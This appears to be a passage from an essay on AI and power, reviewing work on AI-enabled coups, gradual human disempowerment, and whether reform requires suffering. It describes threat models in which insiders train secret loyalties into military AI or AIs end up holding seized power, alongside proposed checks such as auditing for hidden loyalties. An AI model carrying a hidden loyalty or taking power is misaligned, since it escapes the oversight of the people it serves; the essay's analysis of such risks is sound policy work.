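A small group might also take power before anyone could object. Coups, like crackdowns on protesters, can fail when soldiers refuse orders, as the Moscow coup did in August 1991. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to one person. A company insider could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup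 and carry out cyberattacks.

Davidson and his co-authors assume that governments will give AI real power, especially military power, before they have secure checks on whom it obeys. As checks, developers can train military AI to refuse illegal orders, outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions can share access to the strongest systems. Gawdat's disobedient AI soldier would be a very useful check, but somebody would have to require it in advance. People plotting to seize power would also be at risk, because they would have to trust their AI with nearly everything. If they had misjudged it, the AI would end up with the power they seized.

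*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without anyone plotting to take it. The paper extends the intelligence curse from governments and companies to the whole of society. Votes and consumer choices help keep economies, states and cultures serving people, but the need for human work and thought does more. Even history's worst regimes depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. That limit disappears as AI replaces people. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't, the winners use their money to influence politics and culture, and the new politics and culture favour more replacement.

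Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but no longer decide the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AIs outbid them for land and energy. For example, if household incomes grew by 3% a year while AI demand raised electricity prices by 10% a year, incomes would be a third higher after ten years but would buy only about half as much electricity.

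Their argument assumes that each change makes the next one harder to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies notice what is happening, argue about it, organise and fight back, but the societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He expects major social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI, and this conflict could reverse the trend or send it in an unexpected direction.

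Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, but he doesn't show that they will win, and conflict can give rulers a reason to tighten control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that businesses with growing economic power will try to weaken resistance. Who is right probably depends on timing, because strikes and boycotts lose their force once firms stop needing workers and customers. The first few years of disruption are therefore the best time to resist, so it is wrong to advise people, on the basis of a forecast, to sit out the next fifteen years.

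### Does reform need suffering first?

Another argument that the bad years are necessary for a good outcome is that people may reform their institutions only after they have suffered. Perez's theory, in which golden ages follow crashes, lends this some support.

Gawdat's own view is more hopeful. He says rivals can cooperate out of fear, as with nuclear treaties, or for shared prosperity, as with the CERN physics laboratory and the space station. Most of his work, he says, tries to promote the second kind of cooperation. If shared prosperity can bring rivals together, people don't have to suffer before they cooperate.

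CERN is a weak precedent for AI, however. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because modern particle accelerators were too expensive for any one of them, but its discoveries give no member much military or commercial advantage over the others. The International Space Station included both the United States and Russia, but since 2011 American law has barred NASA from most cooperation with China. The prospect of shared gains seems to encourage cooperation best when countries don't fear each other or when the project gives them little reason to.

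Fear has a better record with dangerous technology, and it can work without mass suffering. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 lasted 13 days and killed very few people. Within a year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the effect can fade. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Leaders also had reason to fear for their own lives in 1962, but they mostly wouldn't in a dystopian transition.

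Suffering has often led to reform. After a fire at the Triangle shirt factory killed 146 workers in 1911, New York passed more than 30 labour and safety laws within a few years. The Great Depression led Congress to create Social Security. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that countries in sub-Saharan Africa tended to become more democratic after droughts. They argue that people have less to lose by protesting when incomes are down. The same would be true of people who lost their jobs to AI, though surveillance would make protesting riskier.

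The same kinds of crisis have also entrenched rulers. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany. When the parliament building burned down in February 1933, his government suspended civil liberties the next day and kept them suspended until 1945. *Going to Extremes* (Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries. Far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after financial crises, though not after ordinary recessions. A crisis seems to make large changes easier without determining which changes people get. Americans in the 1930s could still vote out a president and sue the government, but people might be unable to do either after years of mass surveillance.

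Reform doesn't always require a disaster at home or a dozen bad years, though it sometimes needs a warning. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad but very few in the United States, yet Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962. Britain regulated research on human embryos in 1990 after an expert inquiry, without a catastrophe to prompt it. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol largely to prevent future skin cancers. OpenAI paused its training in 2026 after incidents that did limited harm.

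Waiting for suffering to bring about reform is also a gamble. Suppose that in each bad year there is a 15% chance of successful reform and a 5% chance that the rulers make their position permanent. Reform then comes first about 75% of the time (15/20). If surveillance and the falling value of labour halve the chance of reform and double the chance of permanent rule, reform comes first only about 43% of the time (7.5/17.5). These numbers are invented, but the comparison would hold for many others. Even someone who believes that people learn only from suffering should want it to be early and limited, while people can still act on what they learn.
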